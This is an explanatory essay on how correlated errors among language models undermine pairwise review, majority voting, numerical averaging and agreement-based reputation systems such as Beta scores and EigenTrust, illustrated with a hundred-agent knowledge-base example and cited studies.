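Take a set of false claims. Give a model 1 for each claim it accepts and 0 for each it rejects, so its average score is its error rate, p₁ for one model and p₂ for the other. Multiply the two scores on each claim. The product is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. If the errors were independent, FA would be p₁p₂. The amount by which it exceeds p₁p₂ is the covariance of the scores. Correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of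 a score that is always 0 or 1 is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

| Error rate of each model | Error correlation (r) | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 1 | 10.0% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

When two models each have a 10% error rate, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers false agreement to 2.0%. Switching to a second reviewer whose errors are less correlated with the first's can therefore increase false agreement if that reviewer is less accurate.

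In the example of a hundred agents, suppose someone submits one false claim on each of the 1,000 questions, using the corpus's error wherever there is one. Any two of the ninety agents accept the same 100 false claims, so r is 1 and false agreement is 10%, the highest their error rates allow. If one of the ninety is paired with an agent that checks the archive, false agreement is zero, because the second agent accepts no false claims.

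Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and older GPT-J families. The models had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The test claims came from five datasets covering subjects from simple arithmetic to film reviews. The researchers asked each model whether a claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

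With the two methods set to accept claims equally often, false agreement was 13.3% for the models' own answers and 9.1% for one type of probe of their internal states. The improvement came almost entirely from greater accuracy. The part of the formula due to independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Choosing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

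This comparison could hide a benefit of pairing models from different families, because two of the families contained only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other three families. False agreement still fell by about one point with the first type of probe and did not change with the second. The one-point drop was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size. But false agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the models and the dataset. Anyone choosing two reviewers would learn much more by testing the pair than by checking that different companies made them.

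### A lower bound without an answer key

Such tests normally need an answer key, which a knowledge base lacks. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some false agreement without one. They give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the tester does not know which one it is.

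The share of pairs on which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each made up of a true claim and a false one. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they both also accept the true claim. The bound is then 6%, while the real rate is 10%. The bound misses the other four pairs because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, and a consistency check cannot distinguish that answer from a correct one.

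The share of false agreement that the bound captures depends heavily on the models. At their ordinary settings, the models answered "Yes" too often and frequently contradicted themselves, and the bound captured between 71% and 98% of their false agreement, depending on the dataset. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the excess "Yes" answers, it captured 30% to 78%. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. As a model learns to contradict itself less, the bound will approach zero, even if the model becomes no more accurate.

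This is a serious limitation for measuring monoculture, because agents that learned a falsehood from their corpus will probably accept it and reject the correction. The ninety agents in the example would do so every time, and the test would give a bound of zero. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can do better without further assumptions. Swapping which claim in a pair is true turns a shared error into a shared right answer without changing any recorded verdict.

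### How much of the overlap is question difficulty?

The measures so far account for the models' accuracy but not for the difficulty of the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan, shows how much this omission matters.

Suppose every model gets half the questions on a test right because they are easy. On the other half, each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each is right 80% of the time overall, so a null model based on accuracy alone predicts that two models will both be wrong on 4% of questions. They will actually both be wrong on 8%, with an error correlation of 0.25, only because the same half of the test is hard for both.

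To allow for this, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. It predicts the chance of a correct response from the ability of the model (θ), how easy the item is (d), and how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones (a):

chance of a correct response = Φ(aθ + d)

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. The study treated each answer option as a separate item, so the estimates could also account for a particular wrong option being tempting. It then subtracted the predicted probability from each model's actual response and checked whether the remainders were correlated between models.

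Jo and colleagues first applied this method to updated versions of the HELM and Hugging Face data. When the null model included only ability, the correlations were strongly positive, as they were under the methods of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues. When Jo and colleagues added difficulty, the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Estimating a separate difficulty for every answer option explains far more of the agreement than the analysis by Goel and colleagues, who judged difficulty unimportant because their measure was only slightly higher on harder questions.

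Low error overlap after adjusting for question difficulty does not necessarily mean there was little monoculture. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so it has to be estimated from how many models got the question wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will appear difficult.

Their second experiment demonstrates this and shows that overlap is hardest to detect in the least diverse groups of models. They kept difficulty in the null model and changed which models they analysed. OpenAI's models on HELM, which probably share much of their design and training data, showed almost no excess correlation when analysed alone. The excess correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They then repeated the test with 57 simple models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many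 branching sets of rules. When analysed alone, the forests also looked unrelated, because the difficulty estimates reflected what was difficult for forests. Adding other kinds of model revealed the forests' excess correlation.

The ninety agents in the example would also pass this test. If only they are tested, 900 questions look easy and 100 look impossible, and that difference in difficulty would explain all their agreement. Adding the ten agents with the archive would not help, because the null model could still fit the data perfectly if the 100 questions were classed as hard and the ten agents as more able.

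Jo and colleagues prove that this is a general problem, since every pattern of agreement has a null model that explains it completely. To construct one, they group the questions by exactly which models got them right. Within each group, they assign a 100% chance of success to the models that answered correctly and a 0% chance to the rest. The type of question then accounts for every result, so no correlation between the models is left unexplained. With m models there are at most 2ᵐ groups. Real null models are less extreme, but when Jo and colleagues gave theirs more dimensions of ability, the unexplained correlations moved towards zero on both leaderboards.

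The researcher must therefore decide which kinds of agreement don't count as evidence of monoculture, and the data can't settle that. Jo and colleagues advise choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, including a wide range of models, trying several reasonable null models, and investigating when their results differ. They applied this advice to their own data by estimating two kinds of ability for each model. On HELM, the models fell along a single line that closely matched overall accuracy, which could mean that they are independent or that they are too alike to tell. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their origins, such as developer and family, more closely than their skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

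Their objection weakens any claim that a high error correlation proves the influence of shared training, but it has less force against measurements of false agreement. If two reviewers both accept a false claim, it reaches readers whether the cause was a shared corpus or a hard question. The two causes may also overlap, since a question is hard for models whose training corpus is wrong about the answer. The null model matters for judging whether other reviewers would do better. If the question is hard for everyone, replacing the models will achieve little, but if it is hard only for models trained on that corpus, a reviewer with a different source may get it right.

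### Answers without a key

Much of what agents write has no single correct form, so researchers compare the texts themselves. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They tested more than 70 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and reported on 25 in detail. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate program computes from texts so that those with similar content get similar lists. Similarity is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

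The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar two answers can be when their ideas differ. They selected pairs of answers to the same request from the original data that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

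It is also unclear how varied people's answers would be. In new tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, 80.5% of answers from 15 recent models compared time to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Embeddings also merge what a text says with how it says it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separated the two with 25 measures. For each they calculated a score, N, from three average distances:

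N = (distance between random answers − distance between models) / (distance between random answers − distance within one model)

N is 1 if two models' answers to a request are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as randomly chosen answers. The 18 models, most of them small, dated from 2024 to 2026 and included GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| What the measure compares | N |
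|---|---|
| Overall content (embeddings) | 0.905 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Exact wording (a standard measure called BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Standard opening phrases | 0.115 |

The models said much the same things in different words. The sentence-by-sentence comparison probably measures similarity of content better than embeddings of whole answers do, because it correlated more strongly with people's ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning (0.61 versus 0.42).

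The choice of measure also determines whether models appear to be converging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using embeddings of whole answers. The average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on requests for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only from 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families also fell, by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6% and differences in wording grew. On most measures, each model's own answers became more similar to one another.

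None of these studies checks whether the answers are true, and two accurate accounts of the same subject should have similar content. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of shared error than results from tests with an answer key. They do suggest that differences in wording are poor evidence of independence.

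## What shared errors do to a majority vote

If two reviewers tend to accept the same falsehoods, a natural response is to add reviewers and take a vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives conditions under which this works for a yes-or-no question with one right answer. Each voter must be right more often than wrong, and the voters must err independently, meaning that learning that one voter is wrong does not change the chance that another is. When both conditions hold, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

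A majority vote quickly becomes more accurate as independent voters are added. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of nine 98.0%, and a majority of twenty-five more than 99.9%. But if voters are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. Nine independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

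Shared training breaks the independence condition. In the example of a hundred agents, ninety give the same wrong answer on 100 of the 1,000 questions and outvote the other ten. The majority is therefore right 90% of the time, as often as any one of those ninety agents.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as a given group of correlated ones. To derive it, score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average score on a question is then the share of the panel that got it wrong. With k independent voters whose scores each have variance v, the variance of that average is v/k. If every pair of voters has an error correlation of c, the variance rises to v(1 + (k − 1)c)/k. Setting this equal to v/n and solving for n gives the number of independent voters with the same variance:

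effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Every vote counts in full when c is 0, but when c is 1 the whole panel counts as a single vote, as with the ninety agents.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine language models on one test. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Five of the judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, so the other four added only 0.22. At this correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 votes. Cutting the correlation to 0.2 would make the nine judges worth 3.5.

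The formula describes how much the panel's average varies, not how often its majority is right. It also uses only the average correlation between pairs, which Chen showed can hide failures that every model shares.

### A misconception that every voter shares

Suppose nine voters answer yes-or-no questions. On 95% of the questions, each voter is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All nine get the remaining 5% wrong because they share a misconception.

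The majority answers 98.0% of the ordinary questions correctly and none of the others, for an overall accuracy of 93%. Adding voters can raise the 98.0% towards 100%, but overall accuracy cannot exceed 95%.

Shared errors harm unanimous verdicts much more than majority verdicts. All nine voters are right on 12.8% of the questions (0.95 × 0.8⁹). They are all wrong on the 5% that touch on the misconception, and almost never on the rest. A unanimous verdict is therefore right 72% of the time (12.8 / 17.8), compared with 76% for a single voter. Adding voters lowers the figure further, because independent voters seldom all agree on an ordinary question but still all share the misconception. With twenty-five voters, a unanimous verdict is right only about 7% of the time.

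An eight-to-one verdict, by contrast, is almost always right. One dissenting vote means that the question does not involve the shared misconception, and on ordinary questions eight independent voters hardly ever make the same mistake.

This panel would look healthy by the usual measure. Chen's formula for voters with a shared failure of this kind gives an error correlation of only 0.17, which makes the panel worth 3.9 independent votes. Kohli's panel is worth far fewer, yet its unanimous verdicts were much more reliable.

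### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer.

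Kohli predicted how independent judges would perform by measuring how often each judge gave each label for each correct label, then simulating independent votes at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Predicted accuracy if the judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
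| Actual accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The majority's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below the prediction. The majority was also less accurate than the best single judge on two datasets and only 0.2 points more accurate on the third, though identifying the best judge would have required an answer key. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have made the majority more accurate.

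Kohli accounted for question difficulty in the simulation, measuring it by how much the hundred people disagreed. On MNLI, difficulty explained 7% of the shortfall with three difficulty levels and 13.5% with ten. This method would miss any questions that are easy for people but hard for models.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Using judges from different companies did not help much either, since the three pairs with the highest error correlations were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60.

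### When everyone agrees

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI questions, and they were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. This is well below the near-certainty Kohli's simulation predicted, but well above the 72% in the invented case.

The difference comes from easy questions. If the nine judges had made errors independently, at the same rates, all nine would have been right on only about 29 questions in 1,000. All nine were actually right on 290, because many questions were easy for all of them. Correlation makes both unanimous mistakes and unanimous right answers more common. The invented voters had no questions that were easy for all of them, so the shared misconception accounted for a large part of their unanimous verdicts. The reliability of a unanimous vote therefore depends on the mix of questions. A knowledge base that sends only disputed claims to a vote will have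 removed many of the easy questions.

Some of the panel's mistakes are also debatable. On 51 questions all nine judges differed from the human majority, though they didn't always choose the same label. Of these, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity is only part of the explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

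### People's errors are correlated too

People also make correlated errors, because they find the same questions hard and read the same books, so Condorcet's theorem does not describe human voters exactly either. Kohli drew ten human labels for each question and estimated that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Ten models with the same error correlations as Kohli's model judges would be worth 2.2 to 2.5.

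This comparison probably favours people. The answer key is the majority opinion of the same hundred people, so a misconception that most of them share counts as the right answer, and models that reject it are marked wrong. Kohli also drew labels from the pooled answers to each question without tracking who gave them, which removes any tendency for particular people to make the same mistakes across many questions. The estimate supports the claim that models' judgements on these tasks vary less than people's, but it cannot show how often a human panel would share a false belief about the world.

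### Looking for a better rule than the majority

Instead of counting all votes equally, Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, using the answer key, and also tried Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. The largest gain from either method was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. On MNLI, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Dawid–Skene assumes that judges err independently, so when several make the same mistake, it can overestimate their reliability because they agree. Reputation scores that reward agreement can also overrate judges that share errors.

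A third method gave more weight to judges whose errors were less correlated with those of the other judges. It closed 20.6% of the gap on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, but on AlphaNLI it made the panel less accurate than a simple majority vote.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, whose random-string test showed that models' answers can match even when there is nothing to know, tried to get more from each voter. They asked five open models for yes-or-no answers, for their confidence in those answers, and for predictions of how other models would vote. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes in all. The researchers then compared five ways of choosing an answer:

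- the majority vote
- the single most confident answer
- a vote weighted by confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular each voter expected its answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, described below

The test consisted of 100 factual questions, 100 commonsense questions, 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training, and 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. No rule consistently beat a single answer from one model.

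The reason voting failed differs among the four tests. On the forecasts, the models were right about half the time, so there may have been no knowledge for any rule to extract. On the exam questions, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because the exam's compilers had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting will fail at these accuracies even if every error is independent.

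The factual questions are a fairer test of independence. GPT-oss-20B, a small model from OpenAI, was right 74.0% of the time on single answers and 79.9% of the time by majority vote over 25 answers. If each answer had been an independent vote with the same accuracy, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. Voting did not help the larger GPT-oss-120B, which scored 80.1% on single answers and 80.0% by majority. A model that answers the same question many times mostly makes the same mistakes. Across all four tests, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

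On the commonsense questions, majority voting appeared to cut GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 62.5% to 38.9%. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time should be about as accurate by majority vote as on a single answer, so part of this fall may come from how the software read the answers.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Drazen Prelec and two colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 for cases where most people are wrong but a minority knows better. Each voter answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

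The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Suppose 80% of voters say yes and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know the answer is no, but they also know the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". Since "no" actually gets 20% of the vote, it is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly chooses it.

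The rule needs an informed minority that expects to be outvoted. In the hundred-agent example, suppose the ninety expect 98% of agents to give the corpus's wrong answer. If the ten with the archive know how widespread the error is and predict 90%, the average prediction is 97.2%. The wrong answer gets only 90%, so the rule selects the right answer. But if the ten assume that everyone else has also checked the archive, they may predict only 5%. The average prediction then falls to 88.7%, which is below the wrong answer's actual 90%, so the rule selects the wrong answer. Without the ten, nobody votes for the right answer and no rule can select it.

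In the experiments, the direction of the rule's signal varied from test to test. On the exam questions, choosing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time, so the rule was right only about 20% of the time. An appendix to the paper reports large gains from the rule on these questions, possibly relative to the pooled models' accuracy, which the main text seems to put at 5.7%. Both statements can be true, but the difference is only about five of the 35 answers, and both accuracies are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

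The models were good at predicting how other models would vote and much worse at judging whether they were right, so their confidence did little to separate true answers from popular ones. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of the study published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reaches the same conclusion about polling but suggests that agreement between models could still be a warning that a question needs checking. In Kohli's results, agreement was instead a sign of accuracy on ordinary questions, since the panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% otherwise. Agreement is therefore a useful warning only where there is another reason to suspect a shared misconception.

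### Questions that every model fails

A rule that chooses among the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. Chen therefore concludes that the accuracy of any such rule is at most 100% minus the share of questions that every model fails. On the competition mathematics problems described earlier, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of questions, so the maximum was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so voting or selection could improve on it by at most 11.2 percentage points.

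Reaching the ceiling requires knowing which model to trust on each question. On a mix of mostly easy tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, while a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried several programs that predict from a question's wording which model will get it right, and they closed almost none of this gap. One of them, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

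In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, so choosing among their answers could have achieved at most 94.9% accuracy. The majority vote achieved 72.0%. In 229 of the majority's 280 errors, at least one judge had the right answer but was outvoted, as in the case of the ten agents with the archive.

Multiple-choice tests can make the ceiling look higher than it is, because with only four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right letter by luck. Chen gave 52 models graduate-level science questions with four options each, and at least one model answered each of the 130 questions correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers to the same questions, there were 10 out of 79 (12.7%) that no model answered correctly. Models that write claims for a knowledge base also have no options to guess from.

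### Estimates that can cancel

A majority vote on a yes-or-no question is correct only when right votes outnumber wrong ones. When models estimate a number, their errors can cancel, because one estimate may be too high and another too low. Averaging numerical estimates should therefore give models their best chance to benefit from combining their answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 problems from 15 downloadable models and measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. When N copies of one model answer and the system averages these errors, the expected squared error is:

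b² + A + B/N

Here b is the model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low. A is how much its average error varies from one problem to another, and B is how much its answers to the same problem scatter. A larger team shrinks only B/N.

For the typical model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so scatter was a small part of the total. By the formula for effective votes, a team of thirty is then worth 1.10 independent agents. The team's error was only 1.7% lower than a single agent's. It would have been 74% to 79% lower if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth. Once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on a problem, the remaining errors of the agents in a team were unrelated. The agents did not influence one another, but their answers all scattered around the same wrong number.

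Errors from different models were less correlated, at 0.59. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of those models' own teams, but they did not beat the best of the five. None of the 4,928 mixtures tested did significantly better than a team of only the most accurate model. The average accuracy of a mixture's members predicted its error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors predicted very little. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning turned off, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

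### Studies in which pooling helped

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, used stronger models and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They sent 960 prompts to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering five Fermi problems and three business forecasts. For each task they collected 30 answers from each model and a fresh pool of 30, ten from each model. Averaging the pool reduced the error on all eight tasks. The error fell most on the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, from 109.5% of the true figure to 72.1%.

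This method compares the error of the average estimate with the average error of the individual estimates. The first can never be larger than the second, and it is smaller only when some estimates are too high and others too low. In one of the share-price forecasts, Claude's error was 22.55% by either measure because all its estimates fell on the same side of the true price. An improvement on every task was therefore close to guaranteed, and only its size is informative.

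Comparing the pool with each model's own average is a harder test. The pool was the most accurate on three tasks, Gemini on three and Claude on two. On the subway question, Claude's error was 40.7%, much lower than the pool's. Two of the pool's three wins were on share prices, where every model's own average was too low. A mixture of those averages would have been less accurate than the best of them, so pooling cannot explain these two wins. The pool won because the fresh answers happened to be higher. On restaurant spending, the pool's other win, GPT-5 guessed too high and Claude too low, so their errors could cancel.

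Pooling still protected against a bad choice of model. Averaged over the eight tasks, the pool's error was 22%, compared with 29% for GPT-5, 32% for Claude and 61% for Gemini. Much of that advantage came from the subway question, on which Gemini's average was about five times the true cost. Without that question, Gemini's error was 12% and the pool's was 15%.

*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs that models' errors cancel out. Three models estimated people's weights, the masses of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of the three estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual estimates. This test is easier than it sounds, because the median of three numbers can never be the farthest from the truth. But the median also had the lowest average error across the tasks, and no single model was best on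 all of them. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high. Asking one model repeatedly brought little improvement. Telling the models the product's title cut the median's price error from 88% to 45%.

### What separates the cases

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they compare the group with different things. A group is usually more accurate than its average member but often less accurate than its best one. Adding weaker voters therefore helps little when the best model is already known. In Chen's tests of all 455 possible trios from 15 models, the majority was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, by 2 points on the easier questions and 10 points on the harder ones. Someone who cannot tell which model is best has more reason to pool answers, as the subway question shows.

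The voters' relative accuracy matters too. When Chen combined three models of similar accuracy, their majority vote beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

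Finally, the errors must offset one another. In the Fermi study, the largest gain from a team of copies was 21.7%, for one model estimating how many objects were in a container. Answers to those problems varied more relative to the models' shared error, so averaging could cancel a larger share of the error. In mathematics, voting can also work when wrong answers are spread over many numbers and the right answer is the most common. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found much less of this spread on one of their two mathematics tests. On the questions in that test that a model usually got wrong, 65% to 87% of its wrong answers were the same.

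Suppose the hundred agents have to say when a bridge opened. The ninety give the corpus's date of 1874, and the ten find the correct date, 1884, in the archive. The average is 1875, so the ten have moved the result one year towards the truth. The median is still 1874. If the agents instead vote on whether the bridge opened in 1874, the claim passes by 90 votes to 10.

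## Ranking and reputation systems that reward agreement

The vote on the bridge puts a wrong date into the knowledge base, but it doesn't affect the next vote, in which all hundred agents again count equally. A reputation system records which agents were on the winning side and gives them more say over later claims.

Ranking agents lower when they keep losing votes is reasonable as long as the winning side is usually right, because repeated losses are then evidence that an agent may be careless or malicious. But if the winning side shares an error, those losses count against the agents that noticed it.

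### A score for voting with the majority

Johnson's protocol uses the Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002. Each agent has two counters, one for good outcomes and one for bad, and both start at 1. A vote that matches the final decision adds 1 to the first counter, and a vote against it adds 1 to the second. Accepted and rejected contributions count in the same way. The score is the first counter divided by the sum of the two, so for an agent that only votes:

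reputation score = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

A new agent scores 0.5, and an agent that has agreed with three decisions out of three scores 0.8. The added numbers prevent a short run of luck from producing a perfect score.

Suppose the hundred agents vote on 100 questions, and the corpus is wrong on ten of them.

| | Right answers | Votes with the majority | Reputation score |
|---|---|---|---|
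| Each of the ninety | 90 | 100 | 101/102 = 0.990 |
| Each of the ten with the archive | 100 | 90 | 91/102 = 0.892 |

Ranking agents by how often they agree with the majority places the less accurate agents higher. An agent that is always right agrees with the majority only when the majority is right, so its score reflects the majority's accuracy rather than its own.

The same formula would rank the agents correctly if their errors were independent. Suppose each of the ninety still got ten questions wrong, but with the ten chosen at random for each agent. The majority would almost certainly be right on every question, so the archive users would score 0.990 and the ninety about 0.892.

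If each vote counts in proportion to the agent's score, the ten agents' share of the total vote falls from 10% to 9.1%. Further voting barely changes this share, because their scores approach 0.9 while the other agents' scores approach 1. The weights don't change the outcome, because the wrong answers were already winning by 90 votes to 10.

Weights can change the outcome when the two sides are closer in size. Suppose 45 agents run on one model and always vote alike, while the other 55 are unrelated. The 45 win whenever six of the others vote with them, so they are almost always on the winning side and score about 0.99. Suppose the other 55 score 0.80. On a question that the 45 get wrong and all 55 get right, a simple count gives the right answer by 55 to 45. If each vote is weighted by the agent's score, the wrong answer wins by 44.6 to 44.0.

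Minimum scores have a larger effect than weights. Johnson's protocol requires one score to review claims and a higher one to dispute them. If only agents above 0.9 may review, all ten archive users lose that right, and every later vote on an error from the corpus is unanimous. A longer record would not have helped them, because the score of an agent that agrees with 90% of decisions approaches 0.9 from below and is only 0.899 after 1,000 votes. With a minimum of 0.85, all ten would have remained reviewers, so a small change in the minimum determines whether anyone is left to dissent.

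Waiting does not restore an agent's rights either. In Johnson's protocol, both counters shrink over time at the same rate, so an inactive agent's score stays the same, although it rests on less evidence. An archive user could recover by contributing claims, but only ones that the ninety already believe. At most nine acceptances in a row would lift its score above 0.9.

Johnson recognises that agents may stick to bland material to protect their scores, and calls this the "safe contribution trap". To counter it, Johnson proposes a bonus for agents whose claims survive a dispute. In the example, the bonus would go to agents that make false claims matching the corpus, because those claims survive every dispute. True claims that contradict the corpus are never accepted, so they can't earn it.

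Adding better-informed agents would not help quickly. In Johnson's design, newcomers have the minimum voting weight and cannot review until they have built a record. If twenty more archive users joined, they would have to earn influence through decisions that the ninety control.

### Trust passed along from trusted raters

The Beta score treats every decision alike, whoever made it. Johnson combines it with EigenTrust, which gives an agent more credit for approval from trusted agents. Sepandar Kamvar and two colleagues designed EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where users could rate one another by whether the files they downloaded were genuine. Johnson's version relies mainly on whether two agents agreed when they reviewed the same claims.

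The calculation has four steps:

1. Each agent gets a score for every other agent, based on the reviews they have both taken part in. Negative scores become zero.
2. The software divides each agent's scores by their total, which gives the proportions in which that agent will pass on its trust.
3. Every agent passes its trust to the others in those proportions. Agents that receive more have more to pass on in the next round.
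4. In each round, a fixed fraction of all trust comes from a list of agents that administrators have vouched for. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing.

Google's original method for ranking web pages works in much the same way, with links in place of scores.

In the example, the score between two agents is the number of questions they agree on minus the number they disagree on. Any two of the ninety score 100, and so do any two archive users. An archive user and one of the ninety agree on 90 questions and disagree on 10, so they score 80. Without an administrators' list, the ten archive users get 8.5% of all trust, slightly less than their 9.1% under the Beta score.

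The list can matter more than the voting record. If it supplies 15% of the trust in each round, the ten's share rises to 23% when it names only them and falls to 7% when it names only members of the ninety. For the ten to hold half of all trust, the list would have to supply about 45% of it, and the administrators' opinion would largely replace the agents' votes. The administrators would also have to know in advance which agents were reliable.

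EigenTrust is better suited to stopping fake accounts. An operator can open a thousand accounts that all praise one another, but as Johnson explains, the group's trust is limited by how much flows in from outside. The ninety don't have this problem, because they are right nine times out of ten and so even the archive users trust them.

### Acceptance when nobody objects

Johnson expects most claims to enter the knowledge base without an objection or a vote. This is fast, and agents that approve everything have no effect, because approvals don't count.

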